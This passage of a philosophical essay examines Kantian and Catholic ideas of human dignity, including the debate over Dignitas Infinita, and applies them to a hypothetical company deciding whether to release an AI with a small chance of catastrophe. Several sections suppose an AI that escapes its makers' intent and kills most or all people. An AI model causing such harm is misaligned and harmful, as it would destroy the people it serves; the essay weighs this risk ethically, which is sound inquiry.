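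Treating dignity as a value also explains why some duties outweigh others. We need a stronger reason to harm a person than to harm a cat, and Muders suggests this is because persons have more value. He considers the objection that value comes in degrees while dignity does not. He answers that dignity may depend on a basic capacity that a being either has or lacks, in which case dignity would also be all or nothing.

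To prevent trade-offs, Muders proposes that one person's dignity may be incomparable with another's. This is hard to reconcile with his view that everyone has dignity to the same degree, because incomparable things are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equal in value. The status reading avoids the problem, because two people can be equal as members of a group without having equal amounts of anything, as two citizens each have one vote.

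Muders has a stronger argument when he asks what the status is for. Bader can say who falls under the moral law, and that their capacity to act morally brings them under it. That answer may not satisfy a person who wants to know why killing 8 billion people would be so terrible.

Paul Formosa, in *Kantian Ethics, Dignity and Perfection*, thinks we need not choose between treating dignity as a value and treating it as a rank. Waldron distinguishes the two by saying that we should promote or protect a value and defer to someone of high rank. Formosa argues that Kant asks us to do both, by deferring to people's authority over their own lives and by protecting and developing their capacity to reason. In the release case, that would mean asking people before putting them at risk and also caring whether they survive. These two demands could conflict if most people voted for a dangerous release,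 and combining them does not by itself settle which should give way.

### A value that calls for refusing to compare

J. David Velleman (2015) thinks values tell us first how to appreciate things, and only then what to choose. In *Beyond Price*, he describes a person's value as one "properly appreciated by a response that essentially involves a refusal to make comparisons". If a mother were asked how much money she would take for her son, she would fail to value him properly just by starting to work out a figure.

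Walden points out that, on this account, comparing persons with other things may be possible but is inappropriate. Kant's remark about "assailing" the holiness of morality fits this well, because it sounds like a description of an offence. But Kant himself makes a comparison when he puts morality infinitely far above price, which Walden takes as a sign that Kant may have thought such comparisons impossible.

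Refusing to trade a friend for money also may not show that the two are incomparable. Most people would be indignant if someone offered to buy a friend from them, and the philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that anyone who would not be is incapable of friendship. Some philosophers conclude from this that friendship and money are incomparable. Ruth Chang disputes this in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, arguing that someone who thought a friend was worth far more than any sum of money might be just as indignant.

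Velleman is writing about people who consider ending their own lives. He argues that adding up benefits and burdens cannot guide a decision in which the value of a person is at stake, and that love should guide it instead. By the same reasoning, a company in the release case would be wrong to weigh everyone's lives against a trillion dollars, even if it then decided not to release the AI, because finding that sum too small would imply that a larger one might be enough.

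Kant's claim is compatible with estimating the probability of catastrophe. A father who loves his daughter will want to know how often a type of car seat fails, and that probability describes what might happen to her without measuring her worth. Velleman's distinction between the value of a person and what is good for that person, which Muders also uses, allows some calculations about outcomes as well. A hospital can compare two drugs by how many patients survive without comparing the worth of the patients.

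Velleman's account is better at identifying a corrupt way of deciding than at offering a replacement. Once the company has stopped comparing lives with money, it still has to decide whether to release the AI. It is unclear what love for 8 billion strangers requires here, because many of them are ill and might be saved by what the AI discovers.

### Budgets, safety rules and risk

Public officials face this difficulty every day. Suppose a road authority could install a $500 million barrier that is expected to prevent one death. If no amount of money is equivalent to a person, it may seem that the authority has to build the barrier, and then others like it, until it has no money left.

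One possible reply draws on Kant's duty to further other people's ends. The $500 million could also pay for schools or treat the sick, and the people who need these things have dignity too. An authority might therefore decline to build the barrier because it thinks it owes something to everyone else, without believing that a life is worth less than $500 million. But it would still have to decide how much to spend on each, and the duty to help is too loose to settle the amounts. Bader counts this looseness in Kant's favour, since a duty to do as much good as possible would leave people no room to pursue their own happiness.

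In the grant case, too, both grants would help people, and neither uses anyone merely as a means or puts a price on a life. The passages at 4:429 and 4:434 to 4:436 therefore give no reason to prefer the near-certain rescue of 2,000 people to the safety grant's 8,000 expected lives, or the reverse. Kantians, including Thomas Hill and David Cummiskey, disagree about whether one may trade some persons against others. A Kantian who objects to deciding the grant case by arithmetic needs a further argument.

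Kant gives little guidance on risk. His main example of a duty to oneself at 4:429 is the duty not to commit suicide, and he adds in brackets that he must leave cases such as amputating a limb to survive, or risking one's life in order to preserve it, to a fuller treatment of morals. This shows that he did not think his ban on destroying a person automatically covered every danger to life, but he does not explain which dangers are permissible. He is also discussing risks that people take for their own sake, whereas the company would be imposing a risk on others.

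Dignity makes demands on institutions as well as individuals. In *Kant's Theory of Human Dignity*, Matt McManus asks why anyone should reform society if dignity doesn't depend on circumstances and a slave has as much of it as a free citizen. He notes that Kant's political writings nevertheless require a state to maintain the conditions in which people can exercise their freedom. A government that let a company risk all its citizens' lives, without any rules or public decision, would seem to fail in that duty even if no one was harmed. A low probability of catastrophe would not remove the duty, because it concerns who decides and how.

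### Is dignity an empty concept?

Some critics think the discussion would be clearer without the word "dignity". The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in 2003, arguing that respect for persons and their autonomy can replace it without loss. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion", too weak for the moral demands placed on it. He was mainly criticizing religious conservatives in bioethics, but the complaint also applies to a regulator who declares that an AI rule promotes human dignity without saying how.

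Formosa replies that the best answer is to produce a coherent and useful conception of dignity, and he thinks Kant's is one. He separates two kinds of dignity. Status dignity belongs to everyone with the capacity for morality and does not vary. Achievement dignity comes in degrees, and people can lose it by behaving badly. Much of the squishiness that Pinker complains about comes from confusing the two.

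Macklin could accept all this and still say that "respect for persons" serves the same purpose as "dignity". Sensen's reading gives her some support, since he holds that the justification comes from the moral law and the word "dignity" adds nothing to it. In the release case the two terms mostly lead to the same conclusion, because a company that respected people's autonomy would not put their lives at risk without asking them.

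Kant's idea of dignity and respect for autonomy can lead to different conclusions when someone consents to be killed. A poor man might freely agree to be killed for $10 million, to be paid to his children. If respect for autonomy means respect for his informed choice, it is hard to explain why nobody should accept his offer. Kant writes at 4:429 that a person may not dispose of the humanity in himself so as to maim or kill it, so for him the man's consent does not make the killing permissible. Many people will think Kant is too strict here, particularly about the terminally ill, but they are disagreeing with a definite claim about what a person may sell.

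## What Dignitas Infinita means by infinite dignity

The Catholic Church would also forbid the poor man to sell his life for $10 million. In *Dignitas Infinita*, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith teaches that helping someone commit suicide offends against that person's dignity, even if they asked for help. Kant reached the same conclusion because he thought nobody may destroy the humanity in himself, while the Church reasons that life and dignity are gifts from God.

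Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads this doctrinal office, signed the declaration with Pope Francis's approval. Its first three parts explain what dignity is, and the fourth condemns thirteen wrongs, including poverty, war, human trafficking, abortion, surrogacy and online violence. According to Our Sunday Visitor, the office called it a "declaration" to stress the subject's doctrinal importance.

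### Five years of drafting

The office began work in March 2019. Participants at a meeting that October found the first draft unsatisfactory, so the staff started again. The members discussed and shortened the new version between 2021 and 2023, and in May 2023 they agreed to publish it after some adjustments.

When Pope Francis approved that decision in November 2023, he asked for more on poverty, migrants, violence against women, trafficking and war. The staff shortened the theoretical part and expanded the part on present-day wrongs, which may be one reason the Dicastery explains "infinite" so briefly. The members approved the final text on 28 February 2024, and the Vatican released it on 8 April.

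### Four kinds of dignity

The main claim of Dignitas Infinita, made in its first paragraph, is that every person has an infinite dignity that is "inalienably grounded in his or her very being" and remains no matter what happens to them. The Dicastery adds that reason alone can fully recognise this, and that Revelation, meaning what God has made known through scripture and Christ, confirms it.

People also use the word "dignity" for things that plainly can be lost, as when they call a drunk or a slum undignified. In paragraphs 7 and 8 the Dicastery therefore separates four meanings:

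- Ontological dignity comes with existing and being loved by God, and nobody can lose it.
- Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom. Someone who does great evil can lose it.
- Social dignity depends on living conditions. People in extreme poverty live in a way that contradicts their ontological dignity, which they still have.
- Existential dignity depends on how people experience their own lives. Illness, addiction or a violent family can make life feel undignified, and so can a lack of peace or hope in someone who has everything he needs.

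Only ontological dignity fits the description in the first paragraph. The distinction also explains the Dicastery's objection to calling euthanasia "death with dignity". A dying woman may feel that her life is undignified, but in its view she keeps her ontological dignity, so it is not permissible to kill her.

The Dicastery argues that a person cannot lose this dignity because it comes with being human. If other people granted it for someone's gifts or qualities, they could also withdraw it. Paragraph 9 borrows the sixth-century philosopher Boethius's definition of a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature". By this definition, an unconscious man who cannot reason is still a person, because he is still the kind of being that reasons.

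A sceptic can ask why belonging to a kind should matter so much. If a child will never be able to reason, other humans' ability to reason does not obviously give her any worth. The Dicastery's fuller answer is religious.

### Three religious grounds

Paragraphs 17 to 21 give three Christian beliefs that support human dignity.

Dignitas Infinita bases human dignity on three beliefs. The first is that God made human beings in his own image. The document includes the body in this image, as well as the mind or soul, so injuring someone's body also injures a bearer of the image. The second is that God became human in Jesus Christ, and so united himself in some way with every human being, including lepers and others whom their neighbours thought unworthy. The third is that God calls everyone to share his life for ever.

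All three concern a person's relation to God, and none depends on anything the person has achieved. It is easy to see from them why a Christian would think that a disabled child has the same dignity as a head of state, but less clear why that dignity should be infinite.

### Where the word "infinite" comes from

In his *Angelus* of 16 November 1980, John Paul II (1980) told disabled people in the cathedral of Osnabrück, West Germany, that God had shown in Jesus Christ how he loves each individual, and that this love gives each one "unendliche Würde", or infinite dignity. He added that people with disabilities could know that Jesus loved them especially. He was reassuring people whom others might have considered less valuable.

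Pope Francis quoted the remark in his exhortation *Evangelii Gaudium* in 2013. In his encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), he wrote instead that dignity exists "beyond all circumstances". Fernández first planned to use that phrase as the declaration's title, according to a news report from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), *Vatican says abortion, surrogacy, war, poverty are attacks on human dignity* (2024). He chose John Paul II's words instead. According to Vatican News (2024), they expressed more directly the message that God's love for everyone is infinite.

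In his preface, Fernández explains that John Paul II called dignity infinite to show that it "transcends all outward appearances". Francis meant something close to this by "beyond all circumstances".

John Paul II's Osnabrück address does not fit the declaration perfectly, however. A few sentences after calling dignity infinite, he asked his listeners whether they would live up to the dignity God had given them or gamble it away in sin. The German verb is "verspielen", which people use for losing money at cards. The Dicastery holds that nobody can lose ontological dignity. Paragraph 22 suggests a way to reconcile the two by allowing that sin can wound and obscure dignity but not cancel it. John Paul II, speaking to a congregation, may have meant no more than that. Still, his address gives little support to the claim that infinite dignity is permanent.

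The phrase remained in use after Francis's papacy. In March 2026, under Pope Leo XIV, the Holy See Press Office (2026) published a text that describes being a person "with an infinite dignity" as something nobody has built or acquired.

### Unconditional and immeasurable

Apart from the title and the preface, the Dicastery calls human dignity infinite only in paragraphs 1 and 6, and in paragraph 6 it is quoting Francis. Elsewhere it prefers words such as "inalienable", "intrinsic" and "inviolable", which describe how people have dignity and how others must treat it rather than an amount.

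In paragraphs 17 and 19, the English text uses "immeasurable", which sounds more like an amount. The Italian text, which the Holy See Press Office (2024) also published, uses two different words. Paragraph 17 has "incommensurabile", which can mean either that two things have no common measure or that something is immense. Paragraph 19 has "inestimabile", which an Italian might use for a priceless painting. The Italian also has "incommensurabile" in paragraph 14, where the English text calls persons "incomparable" to everything else in the universe.

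These words suggest that no scale measures persons and things together. But the Dicastery also quotes the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops in the 1960s, which taught that a person "stands above all things". Two things are strictly incomparable only when neither is better, so persons cannot be both above things and incomparable with them. Lexical priority, which ranks any person above any quantity of things, is a closer match. Persons are equal to one another, since each life, according to paragraph 52, has "the same value and dignity".

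The advice on medical care in paragraph 52 is the clearest sign that infinite dignity is not a quantity. The Dicastery tells doctors to avoid "aggressive treatments or disproportionate medical procedures". If each death meant the loss of infinite value, a hospital would have good reason to try any treatment with the slightest chance of extending a patient's life, however painful or expensive. Doctors may let a dying patient die, but they may not kill her. Her dignity limits what they may do to her and requires them to relieve her pain, but it does not require them to prolong her life as long as possible.

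The passage on war is harder to interpret. Paragraph 38 quotes Francis as saying that "no war is worth the loss of the life of even one human being". Taken literally, this means that nothing a war could achieve would outweigh a single death. But the same paragraph reaffirms the right to self-defence, which can lead to deaths, and paragraph 39 quotes his argument that the risks of war will "probably always be greater than its supposed benefits". That argument weighs risks against benefits, so Francis evidently did not think that human dignity rules out such comparisons when lives are at stake. Neither remark settles what the company in the release case should do about a 1-in-80,000 chance, because both are about war, which is practically certain to kill someone.

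### Kant's ground and the Church's

In paragraph 13, the Dicastery counts Kant, with Descartes, among thinkers who challenged some foundations of the Christian view of human beings, but in whose writings one can still perceive "echoes of Revelation". One clear echo is Kant's idea that a person is an end and never merely a means, though Kant and the Dicastery give quite different reasons for it.

Kant holds that people have dignity because their own reason gives them the moral law, while the Church teaches that they have it because God made them and loves them. A Kantian can therefore try to convince an atheist without first persuading him that God exists, but the Church's view lets a Catholic explain why a person matters even if that person will never make a moral decision.

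Dignitas Infinita rejects the view that dignity belongs only to those who can reason, because that would exclude unborn children, some people with mental disabilities and some old people (paragraph 24). Kant ties dignity to the capacity for morality, which seems to leave out the same people. Kantians can reply that a baby has the capacity before she can use it, much as the Dicastery says that an unconscious man still has a rational nature. This reply is weaker for someone born with brain damage so severe that he will never reason. Kant's account would also give dignity to any non-human rational beings, since he thought the moral law would bind them too. Dignitas Infinita reserves the word "dignity" for human beings, although it grants other creatures a value of their own (paragraph 28).

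The Church and Kant also differ on freedom, because they disagree over whether human reason is the source of the moral law's authority. In paragraph 26 the Dicastery criticises a freedom that "claims to create its own values" without regard to objective norms. Kant did not think people could make up whatever values they liked, though some readers may take the passage as a criticism of his idea of autonomy. For Kant, the law that each person gives himself has to be one that everyone could follow, and it binds him even when he wishes it didn't.

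It is also hard to see how reason alone could lead to the Church's conclusion, because all three grounds in paragraphs 17 to 21 come from Christian belief. Yet Dignitas Infinita claims in its first paragraph that reason can fully recognise infinite dignity without them. An essay in Commonweal questions this claim and recalls a story told by the French philosopher Jacques Maritain about a UNESCO meeting on human rights. People there with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, but "on condition that no one asks us why".

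The Dicastery does offer an argument from reason in paragraph 6, quoting Francis, who says that human beings have a worth "superior to that of material objects and contingent situations" and that reason can discover this through reflection and dialogue. Many atheists would agree. But saying that human worth exceeds that of material objects is a much weaker claim than saying it is infinite, since a dog is also worth more than a chair.

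*The missing lens and the key weakness of Dignitas Infinita*, in the Catholic World Report, sees a contradiction between the claim that reason alone can fully recognise this dignity and the fact that the Church recognised it only gradually, as paragraph 16 says, while Augustine and Aquinas missed it. This objection is less serious, because people can take a long time to recognise what reason alone can show. Some theorems went unproved for two thousand years, and many intelligent people once thought slavery was acceptable.

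### Persons may not be used or traded

Long before *Dignitas Infinita* appeared in 2024, the Catholic Church taught that persons may not be used or traded. In *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council taught that human beings are the only creatures on Earth that God willed for their own sake (paragraph 24). On this view people do not exist to serve a further purpose, even one of God's, so nobody else may treat them as if they did.

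Karol Wojtyła, the Polish philosopher who later became Pope John Paul II, had developed the idea in *Love and Responsibility* (1960). He adapted Kant's rule against using people and called his version the personalist norm. Its negative form is that a person is not the kind of good that anyone may use as a means to an end, and its positive form is that the only adequate response to a person is love. Wojtyła applied the norm mainly to sex and marriage. Two people can use each other for pleasure even when both have agreed to it, so he, like Kant, did not think consent was enough.

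In his encyclical *Centesimus Annus* (1991), written after the fall of communism in eastern Europe, John Paul II applied similar reasoning to economics. He praised markets as an efficient way to use resources and meet needs. But he held that some needs have no place on the market, and that some goods must not be bought and sold because of what they are.

The Dicastery uses these ideas in its list of wrongs. Paragraph 47, on abortion, quotes Francis as saying that human beings are "ends in themselves and never a means of resolving other problems". In paragraph 48, Francis says a child may never be the basis of a commercial contract. Paragraph 50 condemns surrogacy even when the woman freely chooses it, because she becomes a means to someone else's gain or desire.

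None of this forbids using the value of a statistical life, which is not the price of a person. The release case is closer to what these texts condemn, because the company would profit from putting people at risk without asking them. It would not, however, buy anyone or use anyone's death as a means.

### The Catholic dispute over the word

Some of the sharpest criticism of the declaration came from Catholics. Four days after its release, Phil Lawler (2024), in *Infinite dignity and its enemies*, wrote that calling human dignity infinite invited confusion, because God is infinite and his creatures are not. He also asked what infinity minus five is, a question he thought made no sense because nobody can measure infinity.

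Both sides appeal to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work has great authority in the Church. In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 25, article 6), Aquinas allows that three created things have "a certain infinite dignity". They are the human nature of Christ, because it is united to God; the happiness of people in heaven, because they enjoy God; and the Virgin Mary, because she is the mother of God. In each case the dignity comes "from the infinite good, which is God". Aquinas qualifies "infinite" with the word "certain", and he does not extend even this qualified sense to everybody.

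The American philosopher Edward Feser (2024), in *Two problems with Dignitas Infinita*, argues that in the strict sense only God has infinite dignity. He takes dignity to mean something like worth or excellence, and says it would seem blasphemous to credit human beings with infinite excellence. The argument depends on this meaning of "dignity". Excellence comes in degrees and people can lose it, which makes it more like the Dicastery's moral dignity than its ontological dignity.

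Feser has better evidence in Aquinas's account of how Christ saved humanity. Aquinas held that sin offends God and that only someone of infinite dignity could make up for the offence. Since "no mere man" has infinite dignity, God had to become a man to do it. If every human being had infinite dignity in the same sense, Christ would not have been needed to make amends. A Catholic who wants to keep Aquinas's account therefore has to give "infinite" a different meaning when it describes other people's dignity.

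In *Do Human Beings Have Infinite Dignity?*, Taylor Patrick O'Neill tries to explain what "infinite" means when applied to human dignity. He points out that many words change their meaning with the subject, as when a town and a Siamese cat are typical in different ways. He thinks "infinite" describes how people possess their dignity, and he writes that they "possess a finite dignity infinitely". They cannot gain or lose any of it, since nobody can be more or less human.

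O'Neill's reading fits the rest of the declaration well, but it gives the word "infinite" little meaning. A cat cannot become more or less of a cat, so on this reading it has whatever worth cats have just as infinitely. Feser raises a similar problem for defenders who take "infinite" to mean lasting without end, because even the smallest possible dignity would then be infinite if its owner lived forever. On either reading, something other than the word "infinite" has to explain why killing a person is worse than killing a cat.

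Another defence, the National Catholic Register's *What Is Humanity's Infinite Dignity?*, holds that human dignity is infinite only derivatively, as a reflection of God's glory and love, and calls it "not quantifiable". It also notes that John Paul II's word "unendlich" can mean "unending" or "unbounded". "Unending" is hard to reconcile with his warning about gambling dignity away, but "unbounded" is a possible reading.

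Fernández gave a similar defence by video link to a conference in Cologne in February 2025. According to a later USCCB report, he said that "God's infinite love confers infinite dignity on every human being." This resembles what Aquinas said about Mary, because the dignity comes from a relation to God. But the conclusion does not follow from God's love alone. Paragraph 28 says that other creatures reflect God's infinite wisdom and goodness, and the Dicastery does not think that sparrows, for example, have infinite dignity. Fernández also needs the belief that God invites human beings, and not sparrows, to be his children. He does say this, and adds that Christ's incarnation and redemption made it possible.

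That makes his defence depend on faith. An interviewer for The Catholic Thing asked Feser whether the declaration blurs the distinction between what people have by nature and what they receive by grace, God's free gift beyond nature. If infinite dignity comes from Christ, people should not be able to discover it by reason alone. If it comes from human nature, Aquinas's three examples do not support it, because none of them has infinite dignity by nature alone.

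Feser thinks calling the phrase hyperbole is a better defence, but he rejects that too. He argues that an office that exists to clarify doctrine should not exaggerate in a title, and that the declaration's strictest conclusions depend on taking "infinite" seriously. His main example is the death penalty, which paragraph 34 condemns as a violation of dignity "regardless of the circumstances". He thinks this contradicts scripture and earlier popes, including John Paul II, who opposed executions but allowed them when society had no other way to defend itself.

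Some defenders of the declaration told Feser that an act might violate human dignity and still be permissible in rare cases. He replied that the declaration puts the death penalty alongside murder and genocide, which nobody thinks it permits even in rare cases. He is surely right. If a good enough reason could justify violating dignity, a company might claim that a trillion dollars was good enough.

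But he is wrong that the strict conclusions depend on the word "infinite". In paragraph 24 the Dicastery writes that dignity remains in all circumstances "precisely because it is intrinsic". A person who rejects infinite dignity, or has no religious belief, could accept that argument and still oppose every execution.

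## What Catholic teachers and theologians say about AI catastrophe

The Church's rejection of executions does not apply to a company that releases a dangerous AI, because the company is not sentencing anyone to death. Catholic writing on AI gives more guidance. Since January 2025 the Vatican has issued three long texts on AI, and two scholars, Stefan Riedener and Peter Wygnanski, have made a Christian case for preventing human extinction. Neither scholar treats belief in human dignity as a reason to dismiss the danger. Catholic teaching does reject the claim that good enough consequences can justify any act.

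### The Vatican on superintelligence

The Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) is a note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. Paragraph 9 introduces artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could perform any task the human mind can. It reports that some expect AGI to become superintelligent or to help people live far longer, while others fear that such developments could "one day eclipse the human person".

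*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, discusses extinction in its section on warfare. It says that some AI researchers see an existential risk in machines that could threaten whole regions or even humanity, and that this danger deserves serious attention. It describes misuse by people with bad intentions as the more immediate concern, and gives no probability for either. Someone who counts expected deaths would object to putting misuse first, because a more distant danger can still be the larger one and may take years to prevent.

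The Holy See also holds that AI has the ability to perform sophisticated tasks "but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12). In its account, human intelligence involves the whole person, including the body, the emotions and moral judgement. An AI that cannot think in this sense could still be good enough at planning, persuasion and biology to kill a great many people.

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) is a text by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. It describes infinite dignity as a gift that nobody has built or acquired, and that gives each person the task of shaping a life freely and with others. The Commission contrasts this view with two movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing and even death, an ambition the Commission calls "both naive and arrogant". Posthumanists doubt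 that there is any distinct human form worth preserving, and they would let the boundary between people and machines dissolve.

This criticism affects which benefits can be counted in AI's favor. Bostrom's argument for accepting a high risk of extinction relies on the 1,400 years of life that a superintelligence might give each survivor. A Catholic who agreed with the Commission could still welcome cures for cancer or malaria, but would hardly accept a technological escape from death as a reason to risk extinction. Without those extra centuries, Bostrom's formula allows only a much smaller risk.

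Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins with "a pivotal choice" facing humanity. One option is to build a new Tower of Babel, like the biblical tower that was meant to reach heaven until God stopped its construction. The encyclical has parts on truth, schools, unemployment, new forms of slavery, transhumanism, and weapons that use AI. None of its headings is about extinction. This emphasis fits the reason Leo gave for choosing his name, that AI poses new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour".

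Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Pope Francis on AI, went further in October 2025, when he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Applying these conditions doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction or the value of a life, though scientists could hardly agree that the work is safe without some view of how likely it is to go wrong.

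### Would God let humanity die out?

Some Christians doubt that God would allow humanity to destroy itself. If they are right, there is no point in discussing the risk. Peter Wygnanski, a Catholic priest who has done doctoral research at Durham University on how the Church can engage with longtermism, answers them in *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*. He starts with the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Since then people have had what the philosopher Günther Anders called *potestas annihilationis*, the power to annihilate. Wygnanski thinks engineered pandemics, climate change and AI that doesn't behave as its makers intended could also destroy humanity's future.

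Christians worked out their doctrines when nothing people did could make much difference to the survival of the species, so they could leave it to God. Wygnanski argues that they also came to assume, without examining the idea, that humanity would last until an end appointed by God. Aquinas thought a universe without human beings was impossible. Without asking believers to trust God any less, Wygnanski points out that people who trust God with their own lives still know that good choices help them live longer. He thinks they should now see the life of the species in the same way.

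More unusually, he follows the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and his colleagues in suggesting that God has not fixed the date of the end of the world, and that it depends partly on what people do. Some early Christian writers believed something similar. Justin Martyr wrote in the second century that God was delaying the destruction of the world because of the Christians in it, and Tertullian described Christians praying for the end to be postponed. On this view, Christians who saw an AI catastrophe coming could not assume that it was the Last Judgement coming at its appointed time. It might be a human failure that God did not want.

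A reader who had left the Catholic Church objected that the creeds rule out human extinction. Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, so someone must still be alive when he comes. This is a serious problem for Wygnanski's claim about extinction, and his suggestion that God may have left the date open does not solve it. But an AI catastrophe could kill 7 billion of 8 billion people without contradicting the creeds, since a billion would still be alive, so a Christian who is certain that humanity will survive cannot conclude that most people will.

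In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, Riedener (2021) notes that Christians check their brakes even though they believe God governs what happens on the roads. He sees no reason to be less careful about extinction. After the flood, God promised never again to destroy all life by water, but this doesn't rule out other means, and the Book of Revelation describes the nations gathering for war shortly before heaven and earth disappear. Riedener also mentions Dominic Roser's suggestion that Christianity allows people to give up some control over events. Riedener finds this position unstable, because a God who excused Christians from some precautions would seem to excuse them from all of them. Roser could reply that there are many positions between checking the brakes and trying to manage the next billion years.

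Senior churchmen have also said that people could cause human extinction. Catholic Outlook's *Vatican Meeting on “The End of the World”* reports that Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, told the press that humanity had created the present threat of extinction. In a message to the same meeting, Pope Francis wrote that hope "does not consist of waiting with resignation".

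Wygnanski thinks that if extinction is possible, love for their descendants gives Christians a motive to make sacrifices to prevent it. The human story may be only beginning, he writes, and there may be trillions of people to come, with saints, music and forms of prayer that nobody can yet imagine. St Peter could not have foreseen the basilica that stands where he died. Wygnanski compares this love to the love parents have for a child before it exists, and does not use the trillions to calculate an expected value.

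Riedener also does not rest the argument on the dignity of future people. That would be difficult, because ontological dignity comes with existing. Love is a better basis, since a couple can want a child who does not yet exist, but it is disputed whether Christian charity includes a duty to bring people into being. Riedener thinks charity is more likely to be about making people happy than about creating happy people, so he looks for arguments that do not depend on it.

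### Riedener's case against extinction

Riedener, a philosopher then at the University of Zurich, begins with a calculation that he wants Christians to be able to do without. It works like Bostrom's but assumes 10¹⁷ future lives, with 10 billion people alive at any time for another billion years. The same tiny cut in risk is then worth a billion expected lives. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce, should therefore treat even tiny reductions in risk as enormously important.

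Riedener draws on Aquinas for three arguments that reach a similar practical conclusion. They apply to extinction that people bring on themselves, and he sets aside cases in which another form of intelligence replaces humanity. Killing the last people would be wrong because it is killing, but Riedener asks what would be wrong with extinction in particular.

The argument from natural law runs as follows:

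1. God has given human beings certain ends. People can recognise these from their natural inclinations, and they ought to pursue them.
2. One such inclination is to have and raise children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue.
3. Extinction would put every human end out of reach, for everyone and for ever.
4. If humanity caused its own extinction, it would therefore fail completely in the role God gave it.

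Many Christians reject Aquinas's conclusions about sex and contraception, which also rely on natural inclinations. Riedener answers, probably rightly, that any plausible version of natural law will count against the species wiping itself out, whatever it implies about contraception. But a reader who doubts that an inclination can create a duty has no reason to accept the first premise. Riedener acknowledges this by saying that each of his three arguments can succeed or fail independently.

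The argument from humility uses Aquinas's account of pride:

1. Only God has authority over life and death. To claim a power that belongs to God is pride, which Aquinas considers the gravest of sins.
2. In most scenarios, people would die out because of a technology that they had wrongly thought they could control.
3. The mistake would decide matters of life and death on a vast scale, and perhaps prevent millions of billions of lives.
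4. Self-inflicted extinction would therefore be an enormous act of pride.

This argument is close to Leo's image of Babel, and it describes the release case well, since the company relies on its own judgement that it can control the system. It is less convincing about people who were careful and unlucky. If engineers tested an AI for ten years and were killed by a flaw nobody could have found, they would have made a mistake, but it seems harsh to call them proud. The number of future lives comes back in the third premise, although Riedener uses it to show how far people would have overstepped their authority and does not multiply it by anything.

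His last argument concerns the value of humanity:

1. Among bodily creatures, only human beings can know the truth about God. This makes them his image and gives them their dignity.
2. The perfection of the universe depends on its containing different kinds of goodness.
3. If humanity died out, no bodily creature would bear God's image.
4. Extinction would therefore destroy the most valuable part of creation, and nothing left behind could make up for it.

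Riedener writes that a utilitarian sees only a difference of degree between a flourishing world of people and a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, while Aquinas sees a difference in kind. On Aquinas's view, no number of contented lizards could replace humanity, which resembles lexical priority.

All three arguments become weaker if some people survive. A few million survivors could still have children, pursue every human end and bear God's image. An AI that killed 7.9 billion people and left 100 million alive would commit none of the special wrongs of extinction. But someone who counts only people now alive would see little difference between that outcome and the death of everyone.

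Riedener sets aside cases in which an AI kills everyone and survives. He asks whether the universe would then have lost its most valuable part or gained "a more perfect form of reason", but leaves the question open. Aquinas held that intellectual creatures are made in God's image, but he did not have machines in mind, so his view doesn't clearly settle this.

The Holy See holds that AI cannot think, and the Vatican's texts suggest that a planet of machines would therefore contain nothing made in God's image, however clever the machines were. The Commission likewise holds that no "form of substitution or suppression of the human" can resolve the tension between human limits and the desire for the infinite. The claim that machines do not think therefore matters more for judging how bad an AI catastrophe would be than for judging how likely it is. Someone who believes that a future AI could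 truly understand things will want an argument about minds before accepting that its survival would be worth nothing.

### A duty to take care

Even if human extinction would be a terrible wrong, nobody at an AI company intends it. Aquinas thought an act with a bad effect could be permissible if the agent foresaw the effect but did not intend it. His example is a man who kills an attacker while meaning only to save his own life. This idea is now called the doctrine of double effect, and a company could try to use it as a defence.

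Riedener judges the company more strictly. A professor may not speed over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. Aquinas says that someone who kills by accident, without having taken due care, is in a sense guilty of homicide. Riedener takes from Aquinas that whether a person may accept a foreseen harm depends on how good the intended result is, how bad the harm is, and whether the harmful act is necessary to get the result. He thinks present behaviour fails this test, because research and international safety measures would lower the risk while reducing the technology's benefits only a little.

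In the release case, the necessity requirement might rule out a release that a company would approve by comparing only its total benefit with its total loss. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $800 billion, which is $200 billion less than the benefit. Now suppose another year of safety work would halve the risk and cost $100 billion in lost benefits. The benefit would fall to $900 billion and the expected loss to $400 billion, so the net gain would rise to $500 billion. On Riedener's account, releasing the AI now would be wrong because the extra danger is unnecessary. An economist who included the delay among the options would reach the same conclusion.

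The two methods differ on whether other good works can compensate for neglecting safety. For a utilitarian, spending money to prevent extinction and giving it to the poor are two ways of doing good, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. Riedener treats preventing extinction as a perfect duty, one that a person must always fulfil, like the duty not to kill. A drunk driver cannot excuse himself by giving generously to a hospital, and Riedener argues that charity elsewhere likewise cannot discharge humanity's duty not to destroy itself. It also doesn't matter how far in the future the harm is, because planting a bomb that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as planting one that will go off next month.

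The duty also limits the means Christians may use. Aquinas held that some acts are evil whatever their result, so Christians may not kill, lie or steal to make humanity safer. A utilitarian, by contrast, would presumably have to kill an innocent scientist if that would lower the risk of extinction. Riedener thinks the limit makes little practical difference, since funding research and negotiating treaties don't involve killing, lying or stealing.

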